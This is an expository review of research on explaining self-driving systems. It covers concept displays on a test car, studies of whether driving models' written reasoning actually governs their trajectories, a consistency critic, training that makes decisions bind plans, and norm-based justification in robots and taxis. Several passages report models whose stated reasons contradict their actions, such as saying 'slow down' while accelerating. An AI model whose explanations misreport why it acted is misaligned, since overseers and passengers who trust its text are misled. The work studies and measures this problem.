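### Correcting a driver's mistaken beliefs

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested explanations on a real car with a safety driver at the wheel. The car's planner used a neural network to score candidate trajectories by how humanlike they looked. The researchers replaced the network's last layer with CW-Net, which first estimates the probability of concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle" and then calculates each trajectory's score from those probabilities alone. The dashboard displayed the probabilities as percentages, so it showed what the network actually used to calculate the scores. In simulation, replacing the layer changed the planner's driving scores by less than 1%.

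On a closed course, the explanations corrected the driver's beliefs in three situations.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the cause. The display showed nearby parked cars as the cause instead. When the driver moved the car away from them and switched self-driving mode back on, the car set off.

At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The display showed a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of probabilities. This ruled out the cone as the cause and supported the idea that the network was detecting a vehicle that didn't exist.

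In the third, potentially dangerous case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but CW-Net's probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen trajectories that would have caused a collision. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car each time. CW-Net explains only the planner, so it could not have revealed the safety system's role, but its display gave the driver a good reason to be careful.

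Kenny and colleagues then showed reconstructions of these events to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanation and half saw a generic one. Those who saw CW-Net's explanation agreed much less with the driver's original mistaken belief, with an average rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 in the other group. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a satisfaction score, because the researchers knew which belief was wrong. However, they had selected three situations in which the explanation helped, and abandoning one wrong belief is easier than predicting what the car will do in a new situation.

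The concept labels also need caution because, when the network assigned a concept to a scene in held-out data, it was right only 23% of the time on average. An explanation can misdescribe the road and still be correct about the planner, as the phantom vehicle showed. But if the part of the network labelled "close to cyclist" often responds to something else, the label misleads the driver even though that part does influence the decision.

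### When people prefer what helps them less

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) measured preference and performance in the same people. Participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city of seven by seven blocks. At each junction, a digital assistant recommended a turn and explained why. About 30% of its recommendations were wrong, and the explanations for these included an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, that participants had learned to look out for.

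Each explanation was a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a decision tree, which is a diagram of yes-or-no conditions leading to the recommended turn. In the first study, 30 people used all three formats. They liked sentences best and decision trees least, and they accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees took longest to read, but people using them made the fewest mistakes in a row, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what they had missed. Participants did not perform best with the format they preferred.

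The second study, with 60 people, let the assistant adapt its format to each person. One version favoured the formats that the participant had approved of. Another balanced preference against performance, using

chance of each format = λ × its chance under preference + (1 − λ) × its chance under performance.

λ, which ranged from 0 to 1, depended on a neural network's prediction of the participant's next turn. If the network confidently predicted the correct turn, λ was high and the assistant usually gave the participant a favourite format. If it predicted a mistake, λ was low and the assistant favoured the format that had helped that participant most.

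Participants accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes when the assistant followed only their preferences than when they used the balanced version. They approved of the preference-only version more at the junctions, but afterwards they tended to think the balanced version had suited them better. Silva and colleagues conclude that participants cared most about reaching their destination, so an assistant that helped them get there seemed attentive even when it ignored their stated preferences.

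The balanced version did not differ significantly from one that always used sentences, or from one that considered only performance. Each participant compared only two versions, so the groups were small and the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and planted the errors. A real planner's wrong advice may lack such an obvious clue, and a passenger who likes the explanation would then have even less reason to question it.

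## Do the stated reasons of driving models govern their actions?

CEMA and AXIS find a planner's reasons by rerunning it, whereas a driving VLA outputs text stating its reasons before it outputs a trajectory. Rerunning may still be necessary, because these are genuine reasons, as Langley demands, only if the trajectory depends on the text. The model could instead compute the trajectory from the car's speed and camera images and generate a fitting sentence alongside.

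Researchers have tested whether stated reasons govern a driving model's actions by training models without the reasoning text, rewriting the text that trained models produce, and checking whether the text agrees with the trajectory.

### Training a model without its reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a training set called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan's recordings. Each sample contains images from eight cameras, a text prompt, a passage of reasoning, and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. The prompt gives the car's current speed, its movements over the previous three seconds and a navigation point ahead. Song and colleagues call these the priors. The reasoning describes the lanes, lights and other road users, and ends with a driving decision.

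The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning in the training texts. It was given the scene and the human driver's future path, and was instructed to explain the path without revealing that it had been given it. The training texts are therefore rationalisations themselves, although human reviewers found fault with only two of the 5,000 they checked.

Song and colleagues then trained several versions of one vision-language model, each with different parts of the data missing, and tested them on 14 types of nuPlan scene.

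| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 |
| Images and reasoning, priors without past movements | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 |
| Images and reasoning, navigation point only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 |
| Images and reasoning, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 |

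Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference, while leaving out the priors lowered scores by 38 points in open loop and 13 in closed loop. Song and colleagues derive their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis from such results. It holds that training teaches the model to write reasons and to plan, but that the plans do not depend on the reasons, making the reasoning "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator".

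The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model with no images scored as well as any other, so a planner hardly needs to see the road to do well on the test. Even in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the closed-loop score was 95.06 for the blind model and 95.27 for the full model, presumably because a car that has been standing still usually stays put for another three seconds. Song and colleagues themselves blame the benchmark for such scores. If the priors are enough for nearly full marks, reasoning has no chance to help, and the test cannot show what reasoning would do in a scene that requires it.

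The drop without priors could also occur in a planner that reasoned perfectly, because it would still need the information the priors provide. All the images are from the present moment, so they don't show the car's speed, and without a navigation point the model can't know whether to turn.

Song and colleagues' interventions on trained models are more informative. In one, they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible decision from another scene, then let the model generate its trajectory. The scores hardly changed, at 92.39 in open loop and 92.17 in closed loop. A planner that followed incompatible decisions would surely have lost more than a fraction of a point, although a score can stay the same while the trajectory changes.

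They also falsified the priors. Adding a sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. In another test, they mirrored the car's past movements, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. In every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for a left turn, but the trajectory went right. Since the text was consistent with the images and the trajectory followed the false motion data, the text cannot have determined the trajectory.

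Improving a model's stated reasons did not make them govern its driving. Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning the lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered in each scene. The model learned to name more than 70% of them, but the false sideways velocity still moved its path by 5.77 metres.

They also measured attention, the weight the network gives to each part of its input while producing the trajectory. In the final layer, the priors received 27%, the reasoning 19% and the images less than 2%. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the reasoning received more attention than the priors in the earlier layers, and attention to a word does not show that the word changed the output.

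### Rewriting the reasons of a finished model

Comparing models trained with and without reasoning shows whether reasoning improves planning, but a model may depend on its text without driving any better for it. Manalu and colleagues therefore work with finished models. They let a model write its reasoning, change the text, and have the model produce a new trajectory from the same images and motion data. They make five kinds of edit:

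- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, so that a nudge to the left around a truck becomes a nudge to the right.
- Negate contradicts the decision with a fixed template. A stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed.
- Swap inserts a decision from another scene, for example replacing "slow down" with "accelerate".

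A network's output may shift whenever its input changes, even if the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues also paraphrase each text and subtract the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = displacement after the edit − displacement after the paraphrase.

Displacement here is the ADE between the model's new trajectory and the one it produced from its own unedited text. It doesn't use the human driver's path, so it measures how much the trajectory changed, not how good it is.

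The size of each effect is judged against how far the trajectory moves when the cameras are blacked out. For Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model from Nvidia, blacking out the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 metres on average. The mistake edit moved it by 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is 19.5% of that distance. The table gives every effect as a percentage of the movement caused by blacking out the cameras. The recorded scenes come from two datasets, DriveLM (799 scenes) and PhysicalAI-AV (349 scenes).

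| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

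Deleting the text affected the outputs of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This is unsurprising for ORION, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the written words. AutoVLA produces its trajectory directly after the text, yet substituting a decision from another scene had little effect. The strong effect of deletion doesn't show that AutoVLA used the information in the text, since a missing text is also an unfamiliar input.

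Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text, by contrast, had almost no effect, but all three edits that changed the decision moved the trajectory noticeably. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same architecture, responded clearly only to the mistake edit. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two models differ only in the additional reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that training can make the content of the text matter more.

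Manalu and colleagues read even the 19.5% as a sign of weak coupling. The percentage is hard to interpret because the right amount of movement depends on the edit. If a half-metre nudge to the left becomes a half-metre nudge to the right, a model that fully follows the edit moves the path by one metre at most, and its average displacement may well be below 0.6 metres. If "keep the speed" becomes "stop", a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes evenly to a halt within three seconds stops 15 metres short of its original endpoint, with an average displacement of 5 metres. An average of 0.639 metres over a mixture of such edits could mean that the model followed most of the nudges and few of the stops. ADE also doesn't measure direction, so a trajectory that moved the wrong way would count as a response. Counting how often the new trajectory carries out the new decision would be more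 informative.

### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also tested the stated reasons by erasing the object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 425 combinations of model and object, then had AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models write new reasoning and plan again.

The new text never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the models' descriptions depend on what the cameras show. But the trajectories did not always follow the revised text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck erased, its new text gave a plan to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches without counting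 them, so the experiment does not show whether they are common.

Motion data may explain some of them. The models still received the car's real recent movements. If the human driver had already begun to move over for the truck, that movement remained in the data after the truck had disappeared from the images. A planner that relies on its recent motion, as Song and colleagues' models did, would continue the manoeuvre even though the images no longer showed the truck.

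### Saying left and going right

A simpler check, which needs no edits, is whether the trajectory ends up on the left when the text announces a movement to the left. On the DriveLM scenes, AutoVLA's trajectory agreed with its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases (93%). The rates for Alpamayo-1.5 (71 of 155, or 46%) and Alpamayo-R1 (59 of 121, or 49%) were about what a coin toss would produce.

These results seem to contradict the editing experiment, in which Alpamayo-1.5 depended on the content of its text much more than AutoVLA did. However, AutoVLA's text and trajectory could agree because both follow from the driving instruction the model receives. If the instruction is to turn left, for example, both can reflect it without either influencing the other. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns at junctions.

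Alpamayo's poor result may come from the way Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They checked which side the trajectory ended on and describe no correction for the shape of the road. If the road bends left with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane will be about 3.6 metres to the left of its original heading after 60 metres. If the car also nudges half a metre to the right to pass a parked van, it ends up 3.1 metres to the left, and the test would count a contradiction even though the text was true. The same can happen on a straight road if the car passes the van and returns to the middle of its lane before the trajectory ends.

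A lateral endpoint can therefore detect a turn but not reliably a nudge, and most of the Alpamayo example texts that Manalu and colleagues print describe nudges. Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" trajectories typically ended only 0.01 metres apart. This is somewhat better evidence that the stated direction made little difference, because left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes. With 155 scenes, though, the variation between roads could still hide a difference of half a metre. Measuring the distance from the centre of the lane would show whether there is one.

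### Checking every step for consistency

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness that are easy to confuse in such tests. A planner is mechanistically faithful if its text produces its trajectory. Replacing "keep the lane" with "turn right" must then lead to a right turn, and the planner must have no other way to recover the original plan from the scene. Testing this requires interventions like the edits described above. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker property that an observer can judge from the outputs alone, by checking that the text and trajectory are consistent.

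Their planner writes its reasoning in stages. It describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names an action for speed and one for steering, and outputs a trajectory for the next six seconds. A critic then checks five links:

- from the camera image to the scene description
- from the scene description to the justification
- from the justification to the named action
- from the named action to the trajectory
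- from the justification directly to the trajectory

Suppose the planner describes a cyclist ahead, justifies slowing down to keep a safe distance, names the matching action, and then outputs a trajectory that speeds up. The first three links hold, but the links from action to trajectory and from justification to trajectory fail. The second of these needs its own check because the action names are broad. "Speed adaptation" for a bend could cover both braking and accelerating, so a trajectory might fit the name while contradicting the justification.

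Each link counts as 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it is not:

consistency of the whole = link 1 × link 2 × link 3 × link 4 × link 5.

The score is a product, so one failed link makes it 0. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful planner always scores 1 if the critic judges perfectly. Each stage in such a planner comes only from the stage before it, so neighbouring stages must fit together. Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness, but it is not sufficient. A planner could decide to brake because its recent motion shows that it was already braking, then write a coherent explanation that cites a cyclist who really is there. All five links would pass, although the cyclist did not influence the decision.

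Even the necessity depends on a strict definition. If Kenny and colleagues' test car had written "braking for the vehicle ahead" when it stopped for its phantom vehicle, it would have failed the link between image and description, despite giving the true cause of its braking. Failures of the last two links are better evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the car's behavior then differs from the action stated in its text. The definition is also too strict for any real planner to satisfy, because two action names cannot determine an exact path, so the trajectory has to draw on the images as well.

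### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio to train a planner, after noticing that the usual rewards don't reliably improve reasoning. In a comparison of 200 pairs of outputs from the Alpamayo family of models, further training often made the trajectory more accurate even when the reasoning text stayed the same or got worse.

Checking the links by hand for thousands of scenes was impractical, so the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled them. Its labels matched the majority judgment of four people on 87% to 95% of a sample of 100 outputs, depending on the link. The average Cohen's kappa between Gemini and the individual annotators ranged from 0.39 to 0.72 across the links, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the link between scene and justification, on which the people also agreed only moderately among themselves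 (0.53). Pinocchio, a smaller model trained on 40,000 labelled outputs, some of them deliberately corrupted, reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on new outputs.

The researchers then trained planners from the same starting point with different rewards. The planners trained on American roads, and the table shows their results on about 20,000 scenes recorded in Germany. The last three columns give the percentage of outputs that passed.

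| Reward | ADE (m) | All five links | Image to description | Justification to trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Accurate trajectory | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Accurate trajectory and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 43.4% to 61.4%, but increased ADE by about 16 centimetres, or 3.7%. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final outputs, so part of the gain may come from the planner learning to write sentences that Gemini rates as consistent. The human check covered outputs collected before this training, so it would be worth repeating on the trained planner.

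Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare situations. They had Gemini paint a hazard into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio planner's text responded to the hazard in 18.2% of the scenes and its trajectory in 31.8%. Gemini judged that the planner both recognised the hazard and responded because of it in only 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5 and 4.5% for the planner rewarded only for accuracy.

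On 66 scenes, success rates of 7.6% and 4.5% amount to five and three successes, a difference too small to support the claim that faithful reasoning makes a planner more robust. Both counts are also close to chance. Given how often the text and the trajectory each responded to hazards, about four scenes would have shown both responses if the two were independent. The images were artificial and unlike anything in the planners' training, which partly excuses the low scores, but some failures are still worrying. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the planner trained for accuracy wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

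### Why imitation does not teach a planner to listen

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, offer a general explanation for why a driving model's stated reasons may not govern its actions. Each recorded scene has only one trajectory, so a label derived from it gives only one decision, such as "stop" if the driver stopped at a crossing. A planner that receives both the scene and the label can therefore learn to reproduce the stop from the scene alone.

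Their proof takes only a few lines. Let P(x, d) be the trajectory that a planner produces for scene x and decision d, and let d*(x) be the decision that the human driver made there. Training minimises the average error between P(x, d*(x)) and the human trajectory. Now define a second planner that disregards the decision it receives:

P′(x, d) = P(x, d*(x)).

P′ gives the same output as P on every training example, so it has the same error. Training on human driving alone therefore doesn't favor a planner that obeys its stated decision, and doesn't constrain what a planner does when that decision differs from the human's. A planner might still use the decision, for example because the decision is easier to read than the images. Some of Manalu and colleagues' models might therefore respond to their text while others don't, and their accuracy wouldn't show which ones do.

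The remedy is to show the planner several decisions for the same scene. Commit2Drive uses four decisions (stop, slow down, keep the speed and accelerate), each with a target, such as a speed of 4 metres per second. For every recorded moment, a program produces alternative trajectories by keeping the expert driver's path and changing the speed along it. It discards any that would hit another road user or that a red light or stop sign forbids, which leaves an average of 2.67 permissible decisions per moment. The planner must then produce a different trajectory for each decision. Because the scene is otherwise identical, it can only do so by using the decision.

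Zhang and colleagues tested the result by forcing a decision on the planner and using a fixed rule to identify the decision in the resulting trajectory. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second counts as a stop, and a speed change of more than 1 metre per second counts as slowing or accelerating. Commit2Drive carried out each forced decision on at least 99% of the recorded moments. MindDrive, the earlier driving VLA whose architecture Commit2Drive adopts, did so on 27% to 30%. MindDrive chooses among seven candidate trajectories, but on 86% of the moments all seven amounted to the same decision, so its choice of words could make little difference to its driving.

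The planner needed the alternative trajectories to follow forced decisions reliably. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on what the expert had done, it followed every forced decision in 32.4% of the moments, compared with 99.0% for the full method. This controlled comparison is the strongest evidence so far that training can make a planner's actions depend on its stated decision. The full method did not harm the driving either. Commit2Drive's Driving Score on Bench2Drive was 78.50, while MindDrive scored 73.24 when the same team reran it and 78.04 in its own paper.

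### From the plan to the road

Most of the other evidence is open-loop. Manalu and colleagues and Foutter and colleagues scored single plans on recorded scenes, and Song and colleagues' closed-loop tests used traffic that does not react. A half-metre shift in one plan might disappear when the car plans again, or it might grow if the text keeps shifting later plans in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also logged agents driving in CARLA and compared the stated decision with the plan at that moment and with what the car did over the next two and a half seconds. The table gives the share of moments at which these did not match on speed, on the same ten Bench2Drive routes.

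| Agent | Statement and plan disagree | Statement and actual driving disagree |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

Commit2Drive's statements almost always matched its plans, but half the time the car then did something else, because the agent makes a new decision at every step. It may announce a stop, begin to brake, and decide a moment later to continue. Each statement governs the plan it comes with, but that plan controls the car only for the next fraction of a second. A passenger who relied on the statements to predict the car's actions would be misled about half the time.

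SimLingo's commentary, by contrast, predicted the car's actual speed changes better than that of the other two agents, but had little effect on the planned trajectory. When Zhang and colleagues forced the commentary to state a different decision, the trajectory changed to match at 32% of the moments tested. When they gave the same agent an explicit instruction to stop, slow down or go faster, its trajectory complied 94% to nearly 100% of the time. SimLingo had trained on alternative trajectories paired with instructions, but not with its own commentary, so it learned to act on instructions and not on its commentary.

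Raw percentages can hide this lack of connection. On the full set of routes, MindDrive's statement and plan disagreed only 19.8% of the time on the simpler question of whether to yield (stop or slow down). But if an agent rarely mentions yielding and rarely plans to yield, its statements and plans will mostly agree by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement rate by the rate expected if statements and plans were unrelated but yielding appeared in each just as often. The result was 0.84 for MindDrive and 0.97 for ORION, where 1 means no connection.

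Such mismatches can accompany serious failures. On one route, MindDrive's text output repeatedly described keeping a slow or moderate speed while its planned trajectory accelerated, and the car hit a pedestrian. In recorded scenes where the statement and plan disagreed, the statement was the wrong one in 71% of cases and the plan in 13%, so a monitor that relied on the text over the trajectory would usually have made matters worse.

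### By-product or cause?

Song and colleagues' hypothesis describes many current models well. Changing the stated decisions of AutoVLA, MindDrive and Song and colleagues' own models had little effect on how those models drove, and Zhang and colleagues' proof shows why imitation permits this. But Song and colleagues also call the disconnect fundamental to current training, both by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Commit2Drive is a counterexample to this broad claim, since it too learned from recorded driving and then by reinforcement learning. The text is a by-product when training lets the planner do without it, and Commit2Drive's training data prevented this by including several trajectories for the same scene, distinguished only by the decision.

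That success concerns decisions, not yet the reasons for them. "Slow down to 4 metres per second" now determines the speed, but a passenger also wants to know whether the car is slowing because of the pedestrian. Commit2Drive partly addresses this. Its perception system writes short factual sentences about the traffic lights and nearby objects, which the decision-making part of the model receives. If the sentences report a red light for the car's own lane, the program removes "keep the speed" and "accelerate" from the options. A reported red light is therefore a cause of the decision by design, but a reported pedestrian only enters the prompt, and the model may ignore it. Forcing the decision, as Zhang and colleagues did, cannot show whether the model took the pedestrian into account.

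Using facts from the perception system also avoids a weakness of free text, which can contradict what the agent detected. In ORION, the language model's answers about hazards contradicted the agent's perception in 12.9% of the moments Zhang and colleagues could score, and the language model was wrong in 84% of the disagreements they could check. An explanation that misreports what the agent detected can hardly give the true reason for the agent's decision.

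One closed-loop experiment comes close to testing whether a driving model's stated reasons govern its actions. Zhang and colleagues let hand-written rules for red lights and imminent collisions overrule Commit2Drive's decisions during live drives in CARLA. The rules overrode the model on 7,375 steps, and the planned trajectory followed the imposed decision on all but three. A researcher could use the same set-up to test a stated reason by deleting the sentence about a pedestrian, leaving the pedestrian in the camera images, and checking whether the car still decides to slow.

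Researchers can also remove a pedestrian more completely from a simulation than from a recording. They can restart the drive from a point before the car began to brake, so that the car's motion data show no sign of the pedestrian either.

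## Can an agent justify breaking a rule, and how would one test it?

An agent can truthfully explain why it broke a rule without justifying the breach. A justification explains conduct in terms of the norms that the agent followed, weighed or broke. A car that crosses a red light and correctly reports that this saved 50 seconds has only explained the offence. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (2013) makes the same distinction with a seller who misses a deadline because a supplier has not delivered the parts. The missing parts explain the delay, but the buyer can still ask for a normative justification, such as a contract clause that excuses late parts.

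### Langley's hypothesis

Langley hypothesizes that an agent that can explain itself and follow norms needs nothing more to justify itself, because norms resemble goals. Suppose an agent records its decisions and can report that it chose a road because it was shorter. If it stores "do not cross on red" in the same form as "arrive soon", the record will also include how it weighed one against the other, and the same program can report this.

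Justified agency combines the two abilities, so both are necessary by definition. The hypothesis is not true by definition, however, because the two abilities may not be sufficient. Norms may demand richer explanations than goals do, planning with norms may need a different kind of reasoning, and questions about norms may need new kinds of answer.

The test car of Kenny and colleagues shows how the hypothesis could fail. Its display explained the planner but not the separate system that stopped the car for cyclists, so the car obeyed a safety rule that its explanations could not mention. One could defend the hypothesis by saying that the car was never fully explainable, because it could not give the reason for every stop, but this would make the hypothesis true by definition. An agent would then count as explainable only if it could also explain what its norms made it do. A fair test therefore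 has to establish each ability separately before combining them.

Langley proposes such a test in the form of a lesion study, which compares versions of a system with different parts missing. Researchers would take an existing agent, add explanation and norms to it separately, and show that each addition works. They would then merge the two and check whether the agent gives acceptable explanations in terms of norms. On the hospital drive, the versions might behave like this:

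| Version | At a red light | Answer when asked why it crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | Crosses if that is quicker | None |
| Explanation only | Crosses if that is quicker | It saved time |
| Norms only | Crosses only if a life is at risk | None |
| Both | Crosses only if a life is at risk | Saving a life outranked the red light |

The last answer supports the hypothesis only if nobody wrote extra code to produce it. If the merged agent still answers that crossing saved time, the hypothesis fails for that design.

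Published runs of this study, if any exist, are hard to find. In the talk *Integrating Plan Generation, Execution, and Monitoring for Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley outlined plans to extend an agent architecture called PUG with both abilities. PUG would suit the experiment because it attaches numerical values to its goals and simulates plans before choosing one, but the talk's abstract reports no results for the extensions.

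### A shopping robot that answers for its choices

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, set out to put Langley's definition into practice. In their example, a robot goes shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has only enough money for one of them. It has two rules, written in an extended temporal logic that can count objects:

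- Never leave the shop holding an item that you have not bought.
- Leave the shop holding every item.

The penalty for breaking a rule is the number of items for which the robot breaks it. As in a rulebook, the rules have a strict order of priority, and the rule against theft ranks higher.

| Option | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
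| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The planner looks for the course of action with the least serious violations, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves. Buying only the watch would have been equally good.

The user can then ask why something happened. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, give the procedure for finding the answer:

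1. Check that the thing did happen. If the user asks why the robot bought nothing, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. Check whether it could have been otherwise. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If it could have been otherwise, add a temporary rule against it, with priority over all the others, and plan again. The result is the best alternative.
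4. Compare the rules broken by the actual course and by the alternative.

If the user asks why the robot did not leave with both items, the robot considers the alternative plan of buying the watch and stealing the glasses, and replies that this would have broken a more important rule. The user can then ask which rule, and why breaking it would have been worse. When two plans are equally good, the robot says so, whereas a person might invent a preference. For example, when asked why it bought the glasses, the robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule.

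These answers are faithful by construction because the planner that chose the robot's actions also works out the alternative, using the same rules. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) require this of robots in general. They argue that justifications should track the robot's actual decisions, and that norms the robot can describe should determine those decisions.

For the 2019 evaluation, 89 people read five written dialogues with the robot, which were prepared in three versions. One version contained the system's full answers. In another, the robot said only, for example, that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without naming them. The third had the same content as the full answers but with barely translated formulas in the sentences. Readers rated whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it makes decisions, and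 whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

The full answers scored higher than both alternatives on the first two questions. The version people read accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each of those ratings and 12% of the variation in trust. Readers trusted the robot more when it gave full answers than when it gave formulas (p = 0.004), but the advantage over vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both comparisons confirmed their hypothesis about trust.

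The results mainly show that clear sentences help. According to the 2020 paper, they do not support the explanation procedure itself, because the other versions used the same procedure and differed mostly in wording. Readers reported only that they understood the robot's decisions, and nobody tested whether they could predict them. The robot's only violation, failing to bring the watch, was minor, so it remains unknown how people would judge a robot that stole for a good cause.

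The method would be hard to apply to city driving. The explanation procedure assumes that the robot can predict exactly what each action will lead to, which no driver can do. Its computing time also grows exponentially with the number of rules. When planning, the program tracks whether each rule has been broken, so 20 rules can multiply the number of situations by about a million. Censi and colleagues estimated that driving in Massachusetts would require about 200 rules.

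Even so, this system offers the best available hint about Langley's hypothesis. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes how a user can add or remove the robot's rules in conversation, or ask what it would have done under different ones. Removing the rule against theft would leave the robot free to take both items without paying. If the user then asked why it bought nothing, the robot would use the same procedure to answer that it could have bought something without breaking a more important rule. With the rule restored, the robot cites it to justify its choices. The procedure treats the shopping goal and the ban on theft alike, so it needs no extra component for moral norms.

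That supports the hypothesis for norms that engineers can write as goals with a fixed priority. Other norms may be harder. Langley mentions mitigating factors, which make a violation more acceptable but no less serious, and general norms such as being sensitive to other people's concerns. The robot can also state how it ranks violations, for example that theft is worse than leaving the watch behind, but it cannot explain the ranking.

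### Taxis that learn to follow norms

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) gives an example closer to the hospital drive, in which a simulated taxi neglects its passenger's wishes in an emergency. Reinforcement learning trains the taxi to carry passengers through a small maze, where rain can turn into a hurricane. A separate program, the narrator, works out which norms each possible action would break and lets the taxi choose only among the actions that break the fewest.

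In their example, the passenger wants to go east to a hotel, but the taxi heads west towards a shelter. Whichever way it goes, the taxi breaks two norms because it is not yet at the destination or in a safe place. Going west also breaks the duty to head for the destination, while going east breaks the duty to head for safety. Each action therefore breaks three norms, so counting violations does not decide between them. The narrator breaks the tie by ranking the values behind the norms, with safety above duty to the passenger. It explains that there is a hurricane, that a hurricane counts as an emergency, that an emergency requires the taxi to be somewhere safe, and that going east would oppose safety.

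This answer explains more than the shopping robot's because it names the value that decided the case. However, the narrator explains only why it blocked some actions. If several remain, the taxi's learned policy chooses among them, and nothing explains that choice. Whether the taxi broke its duty at all also depends on how the engineers wrote the norms. The full set includes a permission not to be at the destination during an emergency, but Neufeld and van Berkel left it out of the example. With that permission, going west would have broken no duty to the passenger, and the taxi would have had much less to justify.

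The narrator made the taxi safer but less useful. Over 100 episodes, the taxi's average number of failures to head for safety when required fell from 6.97 per episode to zero. Deliveries fell from 98% to 55%, because the taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out. This would be a bad result if only planning were scored. The study includes the explanation as an illustration and does not test it on anyone.

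The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) also features a taxi. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, is unrelated to Pinocchio, the critic that Foutter and colleagues built to check driving models for consistency. In π-NoCCHIO, models of several stakeholders, here the taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether a norm applies. An argument can defeat a norm, and a second argument can restore the norm by defeating the first.

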